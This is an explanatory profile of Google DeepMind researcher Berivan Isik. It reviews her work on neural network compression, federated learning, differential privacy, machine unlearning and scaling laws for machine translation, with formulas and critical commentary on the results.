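# Berivan Isik: from information theory at Stanford to evaluating Gemini at Google DeepMind

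## Her path from Stanford to Google DeepMind

Berivan Isik is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She works on measuring how good large language models are, and on predicting it before training has finished. On her personal site, she lists herself as a core contributor to Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, which belong to Google's main family of models. She now works on evaluation for the training of Gemini's coding abilities. She finished her PhD at Stanford University in 2024 with a thesis titled *Statistical methods for efficient and trustworthy machine learning*.

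Most of what Isik published as a student is about describing data, or a trained neural network, in as few bits as possible. A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. Large networks have billions of them, so storing and sending them takes a lot of memory and bandwidth. Isik came to this problem from information theory, the mathematics of compressing and transmitting data, and in particular from rate-distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits needed to describe data within a permitted error. Anyone who uses that theory must first decide what counts as an error, a decision that comes up again in her later work on language models.

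### Stanford and her collaborators

Isik earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Middle East Technical University in Turkey in 2019 and a master's in the same subject at Stanford in 2021, according to OGAM's *Sparsity in Neural Networks* (2022), the notice for a seminar she gave at the Turkish university. Her PhD advisors were Tsachy Weissman, an information theorist, and Sanmi Koyejo, who runs the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab. Koyejo co-authored much of her work from 2023 onward, including the paper on scaling laws, which she has since given more talks about than any other.

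A three-year Stanford Graduate Fellowship, a three-year Google PhD Fellowship and a grant from Meta paid for much of the research. Her department, Stanford Electrical Engineering, announced the Google award in October 2023 in *Berivan Isik (PhD candidate) awarded a Google Fellowship in Machine Learning* (2023).

She published with several fairly separate groups, each on its own subject. The table draws on *Berivan Isik*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, which runs to May 2025.

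| Years of joint papers | Main co-authors | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–2022 | Tsachy Weissman, Albert No | Compressing neural networks, above all by pruning (setting many weights to zero) |
| 2021–2024 | Philip Chou, Onur Guleryuz and others at Google | Compressing 3D scans, images and video |
| 2022–2024 | Francesco Pase, Deniz Gündüz, Michele Zorzi | Federated learning: training one model across many devices that keep their data and send only updates to a server |
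| 2023–2024 | Wei-Ning Chen, Ayfer Özgür, Albert No | Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person's data |
| 2024–2025 | Natalia Ponomareva, Hussein Hazimeh, Dimitris Paparas, Sergei Vassilvitskii, Sanmi Koyejo | Scaling laws for language models |

The groups overlap more than the table shows. Weissman co-authored the federated learning papers and the 2023 privacy paper as well as the compression work. Özgür co-authored the earliest paper dblp lists for Isik, a 2020 paper on training spread over several machines. A few papers fit none of the rows. One from 2021, with Weissman, Stefano Ermon, H.-S. Philip Wong and others, is about storing a network's weights on hardware that corrupts them. Another, with Weissman and Francisco Pernice, is pure information theory and bounds how much information can get through a channel that drops symbols.

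### Media compression at Google

Before she took a job at Google, Isik was a research intern there in 2021 and again in 2022. By the end of 2022, she was an applied scientist intern at Amazon. Her Google internships produced two pieces of work on media compression.

*LVAC* (Isik, Chou and colleagues, 2021), short for learned volumetric attribute compression, uses a neural network to compress the colours in point clouds. These are 3D scans used in mapping and virtual reality, made up of points that each have a position and some attributes, usually a colour. Codecs, the programs that compress and decompress media, usually send the positions first, so the decoder already has them when it reconstructs the colours. *LVAC* treats colour as a function over space. It splits space into blocks by repeated halving and gives each block its own short list of numbers, called a latent vector. One small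 network, shared by all the blocks, takes a position and the vector for that block and returns a colour. The network has between 250 and 10,000 weights, while the vectors contain between 500,000 and 8 million numbers in total, so the compression focuses on the vectors.

The standard method is RAHT, the region-adaptive hierarchical transform. It amounts to the same scheme with a network that does nothing: the vector simply is the colour, constant across the block. RAHT stores the average colour of the whole cloud, and then, at each halving, how far the smaller blocks depart from the larger one. Most of these differences are close to zero and cost few bits. Isik and colleagues kept this tree of differences but filled it with latent vectors in place of colours. They then trained the network and the vectors together to minimise

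$$D + \lambda R,$$

where *D* is the squared error in the colours, *R* is the number of bits, and λ sets the price of a bit in units of error.

This beat RAHT by 2 to 4 decibels. A gain of 3 decibels at the same number of bits means roughly half the squared error. Rounding every vector to the same precision gave very poor results, and adjusting the precision to the geometry of the cloud cut the bit rate by more than 30%. The comparison is with RAHT plus a fairly simple coder. The gain over the full MPEG standard built on RAHT would probably be smaller, because that standard also predicts the coefficients and codes them jointly. The five authors hold a US patent on the method, number 11,900,525, which Patent Leaderboard's *Berivan Isik* lists as granted on 13 February 2024.

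Her other media project took nearly the opposite approach and left the standard codec unchanged. Neural networks that compress video end to end had grown to tens of millions of weights and needed weeks of training on high-end hardware. In *Sandwiched Video Compression* (2023), Isik, Guleryuz and colleagues put a small network on either side of HEVC, a standard video codec. Guleryuz, Chou and others had already tried this "sandwich" on still images, and Isik's paper extended it to video.

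A toy example in the paper illustrates the principle by sending colour video through a codec that can only carry grey-scale. The network before the codec writes the colour into the grey picture as fine, regular patterns. The codec compresses these patterns with the rest of the picture, and the network after it turns them back into colour.

Such a system is awkward to train because a network learns by following the error backwards through every step of the computation, and the rounding and either-or choices in a real codec prevent this. The researchers therefore trained the networks with a smooth imitation of the codec and tested them with the real HEVC. Motion was the hard part, because a video codec saves most of its bits by predicting each frame from a shifted copy of the previous one, and it was far from clear that the hidden patterns would survive the shifting. The imitation codec takes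 its motion from the original video, which makes the shift a fixed linear operation and keeps the training manageable. The training also penalises bits, which encourages patterns that move with the scene, and the patterns did turn out fairly steady from frame to frame.

On 120 short test clips, the sandwich gained 8 decibels over grey-scale HEVC when the source was in colour, and 6.5 decibels when high-resolution video passed through a low-resolution codec. HEVC in those modes was not designed for either task, and a grey-scale codec loses all the colour, so a large gain there is not very surprising. On ordinary full-colour video, measured by squared error, adding neural networks to HEVC saved only about 5% of the bits.

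A third result is more interesting because the video was ordinary and only the measure of error had changed. Scored by LPIPS, a learned measure of how alike two pictures look to people, the sandwich needed about 30% fewer bits than HEVC for the same quality. The networks were trained on the same measure used to evaluate them, so they may have learned to improve their LPIPS scores without making the video look better to people. Isik and colleagues watched the decoded clips and could see no meaningful difference from the originals. They also argued that averaging the score over a whole clip makes it harder to game. This offers some reassurance, but much less than a test with independent viewers would. A smaller version of the networks, with about 57,000 weights instead of about 8 million, performed nearly as well.

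*Sandwiched Compression* (Guleryuz, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper with Isik as third author, treats images and video together and gives some of the theory of when such a sandwich is optimal.

### The turn to language models

Isik had done three internships at Google by late 2023, according to *Private and Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Isik, 2023), her entry for that year's Rising Stars programme in electrical engineering and computer science. (The page of Koyejo's lab lists two, probably because it is older.) The entry also says she was a visiting researcher with Nicolas Papernot at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Papernot was later among her co-authors on a 2025 paper about machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model. The paper uses privacy levels computed during training to predict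 which examples will be hardest to remove, according to the abstract on Google Research's *Berivan Isik*.

Her work on scaling laws probably began during the third internship. According to a footnote in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2024), the work was done during an internship at Google Research, but the footnote doesn't give the year.

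Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, using a large amount of general text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, either for a particular task or to follow instructions. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or score from the amount of data, parameters or computation.

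Most scaling laws at the time predicted the loss on pretraining data. Isik and her co-authors wanted to predict downstream performance, meaning how well a model does its final task after fine-tuning. They studied translation and found cases where the loss kept improving while the translations did not.

The translation experiments resemble the video work in that the results can depend on how quality is measured. In the video work, the gain from adding neural networks to HEVC rose from 5% to 30% when a measure closer to human judgement replaced squared error. In the translation experiments, a pretraining dataset may look more or less valuable depending on whether one measures the loss or the quality of the output. Isik does not draw this parallel herself, and the two papers have little mathematics in common, but studying rate-distortion theory would have given her practice in asking which error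 matters.

Two of her other 2024 papers with Koyejo also deal with adapting large models. One examines whether an efficient fine-tuning method is fair to different groups, and the other examines how to adapt a language model to new tasks without damaging its existing abilities. She also continued working on her older subjects, publishing two more papers with Koyejo that year on reducing communication when many machines train one model.

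She still listed Stanford as her affiliation in late May 2024. In February 2025, Bilkent University's notice for an online seminar, *Beyond Pretraining Loss*, introduced her as a research scientist at Google with interests in efficient training, the value of data, scaling laws and unlearning. At Google she first worked on Gemini's pretraining, including predicting performance at scale, and then moved to her current work on coding.

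### Workshops and reviewing

Isik has organised workshops at large machine learning conferences nearly every year since 2021, on topics close to her interests. At ICML in 2021, she helped run a workshop on information-theoretic methods for machine learning and the Women in Machine Learning workshop. In 2023 she was lead organiser of one on neural compression.

Language models first appear in her record in 2024, when she led a workshop on the theory of foundation models, the large pretrained models that others adapt to many uses, and co-organised another on datasets for them. In her call for papers for the *ICML 2024 Workshop on Theoretical Foundations of Foundation Models*, Isik (2024) asked for work on compression and pruning, "statistical and information-theoretic perspectives on model capabilities", fairness, privacy, safety and the abilities that emerge in large models. Her co-organisers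 included Koyejo, as well as Ziteng Sun and Ahmad Beirami from Google.

She stayed involved in compression after that. In 2025 she helped organise a workshop on sparsity in large language models, which covered ways to store and run them with less memory and computation, and another on models small enough to learn on a phone or similar device. Both workshops applied her earlier subjects to much larger networks. Her two most recent workshops, at NeurIPS 2025 and COLM 2026, are about evaluation.

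The talks listed on her site show a sharper change. Through 2023, they were about compression, federated learning and privacy. In March 2024, she spoke about federated learning at a conference at Rice University and about scaling laws at the Vector Institute. Nearly all her research talks since then have been about language models.

She is also an area chair for NeurIPS 2026 and ICML 2027, two of the field's largest conferences. Area chairs oversee the reviews for a batch of submitted papers and recommend which the conference should accept.

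## Compression, federated learning and privacy

### Rate-distortion theory

A ZIP file gives back exactly the data that went in, which limits how small it can get. A lossy format such as JPEG gives back something close to the original and can be much smaller. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much smaller. The rate-distortion function *R(D)* is the lowest average number of bits per symbol that lets a decoder rebuild the data with an average error of at most *D*:

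$$R(D)=\min\bigl\{\,I(X;Y)\;:\;\text{average of } d(X,Y)\text{ is at most } D\,\bigr\}$$

Here *X* is the original, *Y* is the reconstruction and *d* is the measure of error. *I*, the mutual information, is the number of bits the reconstruction carries about the original, and the minimum is over all random rules for producing *Y* from *X*. This minimum depends only on the distribution of the data and the measure of error. The minimisation also gives the distribution that the best reconstruction must follow, and Isik's result on pruning comes from that distribution.

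By 2022, engineers could prune a network by setting 80% or 90% of its weights to zero and lose only a few points of accuracy, but there was little theory to explain why this should be a good way to save bits. Isik, Weissman and No (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, treated the weights of a trained network as data for lossy compression, which required a measure of error and a distribution for the weights.

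People who use a compressed network care about its outputs, but nobody can calculate exactly how a change in the weights affects the output of a deep network. The researchers proved an upper bound instead. It applies to fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next:

$$\max_{\|x\|_1\le 1}\|f(x,w)-f(x,\hat w)\|_1 \;\le\; \left(\sum_{l}\frac{\|w^{(l)}-\hat w^{(l)}\|_1}{\|w^{(l)}\|_1}\right)\prod_{k}\|w^{(k)}\|_1$$

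The left side is the largest change in output for any input of limited size. On the right, the sum adds up the relative change in each layer's weights. The product multiplies the sizes of the original layers, so compression doesn't change it. Small relative changes in the weights therefore keep the output close to the original. The researchers divided each layer by its size and used the average absolute change in these normalised weights as their error *D*.

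They then plotted the normalised weights of four pretrained image networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and Wide ResNet-50. A Laplacian distribution fitted the weights better than the Gaussian that earlier work had assumed. Its density, (λ/2)e<sup>−λ|u|</sup>, has a sharp peak at zero, and the mean absolute value of the weights is 1/λ.

For a Laplacian source and absolute error, the rate-distortion function was already known:

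$$R(D) = -\log(\lambda D)\quad\text{for } D\le 1/\lambda,$$

and zero for any larger *D*. A logarithm to base 2 gives the answer in bits. In the best reconstruction, a share λ²D² of the weights is exactly zero.

The reconstruction contains zeros because the density of the original weights has a sharp peak at zero, where its slope drops by λ². At the optimum, each original weight equals its reconstruction plus an independent error, and the errors follow a Laplacian distribution with average size *D*. The density of this sum can have a sharp peak at zero only if some reconstructed weights are exactly zero. The slope of the error density drops by 1/D² at its own peak, so if a share *p* of the reconstructed weights are zero, the slope of the sum's density drops by p/D² at zero. Setting this equal to λ² gives p = λ²D².

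With λ = 1, the average weight has size 1 and the numbers are as follows.

| Permitted error *D* | Bits per weight | Share of exact zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The share of zeros is 2<sup>−2R</sup>, where R is the number of bits per weight, so it falls quickly as R grows. At 4 bits per weight it is only 0.4%. The formula leads to heavy pruning only when R is much less than one bit.

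### The SuRP algorithm

*R(D)* is a limit, and Shannon's own way of reaching it is impractical. It searches a random list of candidate reconstructions, and the length of the list grows exponentially with the number of weights. Isik and colleagues designed a practical alternative, SuRP (successive refinement for pruning), which starts from a network of zeros and fills it in:

1. The encoder picks at random one weight above a threshold and one below minus the threshold, and sends their positions.
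2. The decoder adds the threshold value at the first position and subtracts it at the second.
3. The encoder removes the same amounts from its own copy, which leaves the part still to be described. Both sides then lower the threshold slightly and repeat.

The message contains only λ and a list of positions. The encoder never picks weights that stay below the threshold, so they remain zero. The researchers proved that, at rates near zero, the efficiency with which a single step uses its bits approaches the theoretical limit as the number of weights grows. In the pruning experiments, they stopped SuRP at a target share of zeros, retrained the surviving weights and ran it again, removing 20% of the survivors each time.

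On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a VGG-16 network reached 91.21% accuracy after SuRP pruned 98.85% of its weights. LAMP, a strong earlier method, reached 91.07%. SuRP's results varied by about 0.24 points over five runs, so this is close to a tie. SuRP was also level with Adaptive pruning on the larger ImageNet dataset. With 80% of a ResNet-50's weights pruned, SuRP reached 75.54% and Adaptive pruning 75.60%. With 90% pruned, SuRP reached 73.95% and Adaptive pruning 73.90%.

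SuRP's biggest lead over LAMP on CIFAR-10 was five points, on an EfficientNet-B0 network with 99.26% of its weights pruned (70.76% accuracy against 65.76%). On ResNet-20, it led by nearly four points with 79% of the weights pruned. But it already led by more than three points (92.47% against 89.12%) with only 20% pruned, when pruning should do little harm, so most of that lead probably comes from a better-trained starting network. The lead fell to 0.37 points with 98.56% pruned, then widened again at higher levels.

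SuRP also makes small files. It shrank a 1.72 MB network for recognising handwritten digits to 7 KB with no loss of accuracy, while DeepCABAC, a compression method built on video coding techniques, needed 12 KB. Retraining reduces this saving, because it moves the surviving weights away from the values that the list of positions describes.

### Does good compression have to prune?

Isik and colleagues concluded that a good compression algorithm must prune, explicitly or implicitly. This follows from their assumptions but depends heavily on them. In the standard textbook case of Gaussian weights and squared error, the best reconstruction is also Gaussian and has no exact zeros, so compression makes the weights smaller and less precise without removing any.

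The Laplacian fit varies by layer. In an appendix, the researchers reported that layers near the input look more Gaussian and layers near the output more Laplacian. The later layers hold most of the weights, so the network as a whole looks Laplacian. The researchers suggested that layer-by-layer pruning might need different strategies for the two kinds of layer. The calculation also assumes the weights are independent, so it ignores any pattern among them that a better compressor could use.

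The bound is proved for fully connected networks, but the tests use VGG-16 and ResNets, which consist mostly of convolutional layers that reuse the same small set of weights across an image. A similar bound probably holds for convolutions, since they are also linear operations, but each reused weight would count many times. Even where the bound applies, it may be far larger than the real change in output, because it multiplies the sizes of all the layers.

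The theory explains well why pruning works when very few bits are available, but it doesn't prove that every good compressor has to prune. The near-ties with LAMP and Adaptive pruning don't show whether that is true.

### Federated learning with frozen weights

Compression matters even more when a network has to be sent repeatedly, as in federated learning, where the server averages the devices' updates and sends out a new model in every round. At full precision, an update takes 32 bits per parameter, and uploading is usually the bottleneck.

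Isik and colleagues tried SuRP on such updates in a small digit-recognition test. SuRP reached 99.1% accuracy with 218 bytes, while rTop-k, the method from Isik's 2020 paper with Özgür, needed 2.05 KB for the same accuracy. Some of the difference is because they assumed a naive encoding for rTop-k.

*Sparse Random Networks for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Isik, Pase and colleagues, 2022) introduced FedPM, short for federated probabilistic mask training. The devices leave the network's random weights unchanged and learn only which ones to keep. This relies on an earlier finding that a large network with random weights contains smaller networks that perform well without training.

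The server sends out a random seed, which every device uses to generate the same network. Each weight is either +σ or −σ, for a fixed σ, and never changes. The devices instead learn a probability of keeping each weight. During training, a device draws a yes-or-no mask from its current probabilities, runs the network with only the kept weights, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce its error. At the end of the round it draws one more mask and uploads it. The server averages the masks to get new probabilities for the next round. The finished model consists of the seed and one mask.

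Sending a random draw instead of a probability loses information, but averaging recovers much of it. With *d* parameters and *K* devices, the expected squared error of the averaged mask, summed over all parameters, is at most

$$\frac{d}{4K}.$$

A yes-or-no draw with probability θ has variance θ(1−θ), which is at most 1/4. Averaging *K* independent draws divides the variance by *K*, and summing over *d* parameters gives the bound. With ten devices, the typical error on each probability is at most about 0.16. The average is also unbiased, meaning it is not systematically too high or too low.

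A mask takes at most one bit per parameter, and less if ones and zeros are not equally common. Arithmetic coding, a standard lossless method, gets close to the entropy, −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits per parameter, where *p* is the share of ones. A mask with 30% ones takes about 0.88 bits per parameter.

Isik and colleagues tested FedPM on four image datasets: MNIST and EMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared it with SignSGD, TernGrad, QSGD, DRIVE and EDEN, which compress ordinary weight updates to around one bit per parameter, and with FedMask, which also learns masks but without random draws. FedPM was the most accurate on all four datasets when the data was evenly mixed across ten devices and all of them took part. The finished models took up 0.80 to 0.96 bits per parameter, compared with 32 for a network with trained weights.

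They then made the task harder by giving each device images from only two or four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and letting only some devices take part in each round. Here the server kept a running count of yes and no votes for each weight over several rounds and reset it periodically. With four classes per device and half the devices taking part, FedPM reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for EDEN, the best rival. FedPM fell slightly behind EDEN in one setting, with two classes per device and 20% of the devices taking part, where it reached 37.2% compared with EDEN's 38.0%.

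FedPM reduces the number of bits sent less reliably than it improves accuracy. When only 10% of devices took part, its bitrate rose to nearly one bit per parameter, while DRIVE and EDEN stayed at 0.885. FedPM also compresses only the upload, and the server still sends back a full set of probabilities.

An independent follow-up, *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning via Regularized Sparse Random Networks* (Mestoukirdi, Esrafilian and colleagues, 2023), showed that FedPM leaves many unnecessary weights switched on. Because so many of the smaller networks work well, training does little to favour a sparse one. The researchers added a small penalty for every weight that a device is likely to keep. With data spread evenly across devices, this saved a further 0.25 bits per parameter on CIFAR-100, 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on MNIST, at about the same accuracy. With uneven data on MNIST, it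 saved 0.35 bits but reduced accuracy by about 2%. FedPM by itself therefore produces less sparse networks than the title of Isik's paper implies, although the fix is simple and keeps the rest of the method.

### Differential privacy and mean estimation

Keeping data on a device doesn't make the data private, because an update can reveal what the device trained on. Differential privacy puts a limit on this. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data and any set *S* of possible outputs,

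$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A small ε means nobody can learn much about one person from the output, and δ allows for a small chance of failure. In the central version, people trust the server with their data or updates, and the server adds noise before releasing anything. In the local version, people don't trust the server, so each device randomises its message before sending it.

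FedPM's random masks give some extra privacy, but the known bound on how much information leaks grows with the number of parameters. Isik and colleagues showed the benefit only on a toy problem with five parameters, and it would probably disappear in a real network.

Her later privacy papers study distributed mean estimation, a simpler problem central to federated learning. Each of *n* users holds a vector, such as a model update, and the server estimates their average with as little error as possible. Each user may send only *b* bits and must satisfy a privacy limit.

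Earlier methods were "order-optimal" under limits on both communication and privacy, meaning their error grows at the right rate but may be several times larger than necessary. In *Exact Optimality of Communication-Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Distributed Mean Estimation* (2023), Isik, Chen and colleagues looked for the true minimum. They studied the worst-case error over all inputs for unbiased estimates, with local privacy and vectors of length 1, and assumed that each user shares a source of random numbers with the server.

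Under these conditions they proved three things:

- Some best scheme always takes the form of a random codebook. The user and the server generate the same 2<sup>b</sup> vectors, the user sends the number of one of them, and the server looks it up and averages the results.
- No codebook can beat the best one that is rotationally symmetric, which means that it treats all directions alike.
- For one such codebook, a randomly rotated simplex, they found the exactly optimal way to choose which number to send. A simplex is a set of vectors spaced as far apart as possible.

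The optimal rule favours the *k* vectors closest to the user's own, for a suitable *k*. Each of these is e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely to be sent as each of the rest, the most the privacy limit allows. For example, with 3 bits, ε = 3 and *k* = 1, the user sends the closest of eight vectors about 74% of the time and each of the others about 4% of the time. The server's codebook uses longer vectors to offset these random errors, so the estimate is right on average.

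The "exact optimality" in the title is only partly proved, because it remains a conjecture that the simplex is the best codebook. In simulations with 5,000 users and 500-dimensional vectors, the method clearly beat two order-optimal rivals, SQKR and MMRC. Its error came close to that of PrivUnitG, a near-optimal private method with no limit on bits. The data were synthetic, and the researchers didn't train a model with the method.

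### Streaming privacy and unlearning

*Improved Communication-Privacy Trade-offs in L_2 Mean Estimation under Streaming Differential Privacy* (Chen, Isik and colleagues, ICML 2024) is a follow-up that moved to the central version of differential privacy and to real training tasks. Each device sends a random selection of the entries in its update, and the server then adds noise. Because an observer of the result can't tell which entries a device sent, the random selection already protects privacy, and the server can add less noise.

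The idea came from *Privacy Amplification via Compression* (2023), whose analysis relied only on the largest value that any entry could take. This overstated each person's influence and led to too much noise. Chen and colleagues also accounted for the overall length of the update, which brings the noise for large models close to what an uncompressed method needs.

They extended the proof to streaming privacy, where the server releases results every round and links the noise between rounds, usually to improve accuracy. This is harder to analyse because each update depends on earlier releases, which depend on which entries the devices sent earlier.

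The tests used handwriting from 3,400 users and Stack Overflow posts from more than 342,000. The method compressed updates at least 100-fold in ordinary private training, where the noise is independent in each round. In the streaming case, compression was generally lower and results were more sensitive to the training settings.

Isik's 2025 paper on unlearning applies differential privacy to a different problem, removing an example from a trained model. The surest way is to retrain without the example, but this takes too much compute for large models. Fine-tuning the model on the remaining data until it is statistically close to a retrained one takes less. Standard differential privacy would treat every example as the most influential one possible, and so overestimate the work needed to remove most of them.

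Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, calculated a separate privacy loss for each example from how strongly it influenced the weight updates during training. They proved that the number of fine-tuning steps needed to unlearn an example grows with the logarithm of its privacy loss, so multiplying the loss by ten adds a roughly fixed number of steps. The proof covers one example at a time and requires added noise in both training and fine-tuning. It also leaves a small gap between the unlearned model and one retrained without the example, which more fine-tuning can't close.

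In experiments, the privacy losses also predicted how hard examples were to unlearn with ordinary fine-tuning, which adds no noise. Several measures of difficulty that need less computation agreed closely with the privacy losses, but the privacy losses better identified the groups of examples that were hardest to remove.

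## Predicting translation quality from pretraining data

In Isik's best-known paper, she and her colleagues asked whether pretraining a model on more text before fine-tuning it on translations makes the final translations better, and whether a few early measurements can predict the gain. These questions matter to teams building translation models because every extra step of pretraining costs money. Isik and her colleagues first posted the paper in February 2024. For the 2025 version at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, they replaced "of Large Language Models" in the title with "in Machine Translation", which describes the evidence more accurately.

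### BLEU, COMET and loss

BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations, counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{brevity penalty}\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p*<sub>n</sub> is the share of *n*-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. The brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs that are too short. People usually report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

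If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat is on the mat", five of the model's six words match, as do three of its five pairs, one of its four triples and none of its three four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is zero although only one word differs, so researchers pool the counts over a whole test set. BLEU also penalises a correct translation that uses different words from the reference. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, takes the source, the output and the reference as input, so it can score a good paraphrase highly.

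Cross-entropy loss on the translation data measures how well the model predicts each next word of the reference translation given the correct words before it. When the model translates, it must continue from its own words, including its mistakes, so a lower loss does not always mean better translations.

### The experiments

The main model was T5-3B, the 3-billion-parameter version of a 2019 Google model. Its encoder processes the source sentence and its decoder generates the translation. Isik and colleagues pretrained it on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, using either one language or a mixture of English and one other. A full run took a million steps, each using 256 sequences of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), for a total of about 131 billion tokens. They stopped the Romanian run after 510,000 steps because the text would have started to repeat. Since no run repeated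 any text, they could treat a checkpoint saved partway through as a model pretrained on a smaller dataset.

The researchers then fine-tuned these checkpoints to translate from English into German, French or Romanian. The full translation sets contain 3 billion tokens for German, 21 billion for French and 312 million for Romanian. The researchers also used small random samples, from 625,000 tokens for Romanian to 210 million for French, to see how the value of pretraining depends on the amount of translation data. The paper gives the length of fine-tuning as 300 steps, which would cover less than 20 million tokens. This is probably a mistake for 300,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, because fine-tuning took five to seven hours and a million steps of pretraining took 15 to 20 hours.

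For each combination of pretraining text and translation set, they fitted a law to the four checkpoints with the least pretraining and tested it on the later ones.

### The two laws

For translation scores, the law is

$$f(D)=\bigl(\log(A\,D^{\alpha})\bigr)^{\beta},$$

where *D* is the number of pretraining tokens and *A*, α and β are coefficients to fit. The part inside the outer brackets equals log *A* + α log *D*, so the score depends on the logarithm of the amount of data. To take an invented example, let β = 1 and α = 2 and use natural logarithms. Each doubling of the data then adds 2 × 0.693, or about 1.39 points, whether it is from 1 billion tokens to 2 billion or from 50 billion to 100 billion. In most of the real fits β is below 1, which means that each doubling adds less than the one before.

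For the loss on the translation data, the law is

$$L(D)=E+\frac{A}{D^{\alpha}},$$

with its own *A* and α. *E* is the floor that the loss approaches as the data grows. Earlier researchers had used the same form for pretraining loss. In one of the German fits α is 0.64, so each doubling of the data removes about 36% of the loss that remains above the floor.

When half the pretraining text was English and half was in the target language, BLEU and COMET scores rose steadily with more pretraining data. The gain shrank as the number of translations used for fine-tuning grew. If the logarithms are natural and *D* is counted in tokens, the published coefficients for German imply that doubling the pretraining text from 66 to 131 billion tokens adds about 1.8 BLEU points with 6 million tokens of translations, 1.3 points with 31 million and 0.5 points with 3 billion. With the largest translation sets,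 pretrained models did little or no better than a model trained on the translations alone. As the researchers acknowledge, few tasks have that many examples, so pretraining still matters for most of them.

The largest prediction error for BLEU in these matched cases was 0.061, measured as Huber loss rather than in BLEU points. This loss squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of outliers. If the researchers calculated it directly on BLEU scores, 0.061 corresponds to a miss of about 0.66 points with their settings, which is very good. However, they fitted the law to the logarithms of the scores, and on that scale 0.061 would mean predictions wrong by nearly a factor of two. It is more plausible that they calculated the loss on the scores themselves, since they describe all these curves as fitting well.

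The individual coefficients mean very little. Across the 18 BLEU fits the paper lists for the 3-billion-parameter model, α ranges from about 0.00003 to 380 trillion. Each fit has three coefficients and only four points, so very different combinations of coefficients can produce nearly the same curve. Readers can use a fitted curve to extrapolate, but they can't interpret α as a rate of learning or apply it to another language.

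### When more data made the translations worse

To describe how well the pretraining text suits a translation task, Isik and colleagues defined a data alignment score:

$$\mathcal{A}=P_sP_t+0.7\,P_s+0.8\,P_t$$

*P*<sub>s</sub> and *P*<sub>t</sub> are the shares of the source and target languages in the pretraining text. For English to French, an even mixture scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1. English alone scores 0.7 and French alone 0.8, while text in neither language scores 0. The researchers don't derive the weights 0.7 and 0.8 and say other definitions are possible.

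With English-only pretraining and the two smaller French translation sets, BLEU followed the law at first. Past a certain amount of pretraining data, it fluctuated and sometimes fell. The loss kept improving smoothly, so anyone watching only the loss would have concluded that the extra English text was helping.

The table shows where the BLEU law held in the comparison of pretraining datasets.

| Pretraining text | Alignment score | English to German | English to French |
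| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half English, half target language | 1 | Held | Held |
| Target language only | 0.8 | Held | Held |
| English only | 0.7 | Held | Broke |
| Romanian only | 0 | Held | Broke |
| French only (German task) or German only (French task) | 0 | Held | Broke |

The alignment score doesn't explain this pattern. English-only text scores 0.7 for both tasks, yet the law failed only for French. It also held for Romanian. Text that scores 0 still gave a good fit for German. The score is also only a rough guide to quality. French-only text scores closer to English-only text than to the even mixture, but in the experiments it did almost as well as the mixture, while English-only text did much worse. The researchers think this is because the model has to write in French.

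The small size of the fine-tuning set, which they also suggest as a cause, can't be the whole explanation either, because the French samples that didn't follow the law had 42 and 210 million tokens, while the German samples that did had 6 and 31 million. The law also failed in the same place for a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and COMET behaved like BLEU, so the failure is probably not specific to one model or measure. The translations' wording matched the reference less often, but they weren't too short, since the brevity penalty never applied. The difference between French and German remains unexplained.

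The paper's main claim is that the law works when the data is "sufficiently" aligned with the task. Without an independent measure of alignment, this claim is nearly circular, because the researchers also treat a failure of the law as a sign of poor alignment. The narrower observation that, for French, the three datasets where the law failed also gave the lowest BLEU scores is better supported.

The French results also contradict an earlier rule. In 2021, Mitchell Gordon, Kevin Duh and Jared Kaplan proposed that BLEU depends exponentially on the loss. The German results fit this rule, but in the French results BLEU sometimes rose while the loss got worse.

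### Deciding whether a dataset is worth using

Isik and colleagues turned their findings into a procedure for judging a pretraining dataset:

1. Pretrain on the dataset for as long as the budget allows. From time to time, fine-tune a checkpoint and record its score on the task, preferably with BLEU or COMET and not the loss.
2. Once there are three scores, try to fit the law.
3. If the scores go up and down, expect little from more of this data. Compare the best checkpoint with a model that had no pretraining, to see what the dataset has contributed so far.
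4. If the law fits, use it to predict the score with more data. Drop the dataset if the prediction is too low. Otherwise, continue until the model reaches the target score or the law breaks.

Measuring the task itself is sound advice, but the early prediction is less reliable than the procedure implies. A curve with three coefficients can usually pass close to three rising points, so a good fit at that stage is weak evidence. In the French case, BLEU followed the law for the first few checkpoints, so the procedure would have revealed the problem only once the scores had stopped rising.

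The method is also slow at this scale. Fine-tuning four checkpoints would take 20 to 28 hours on the researchers' hardware, longer than all of pretraining. The tradeoff is much better for a large model with months of pretraining ahead.

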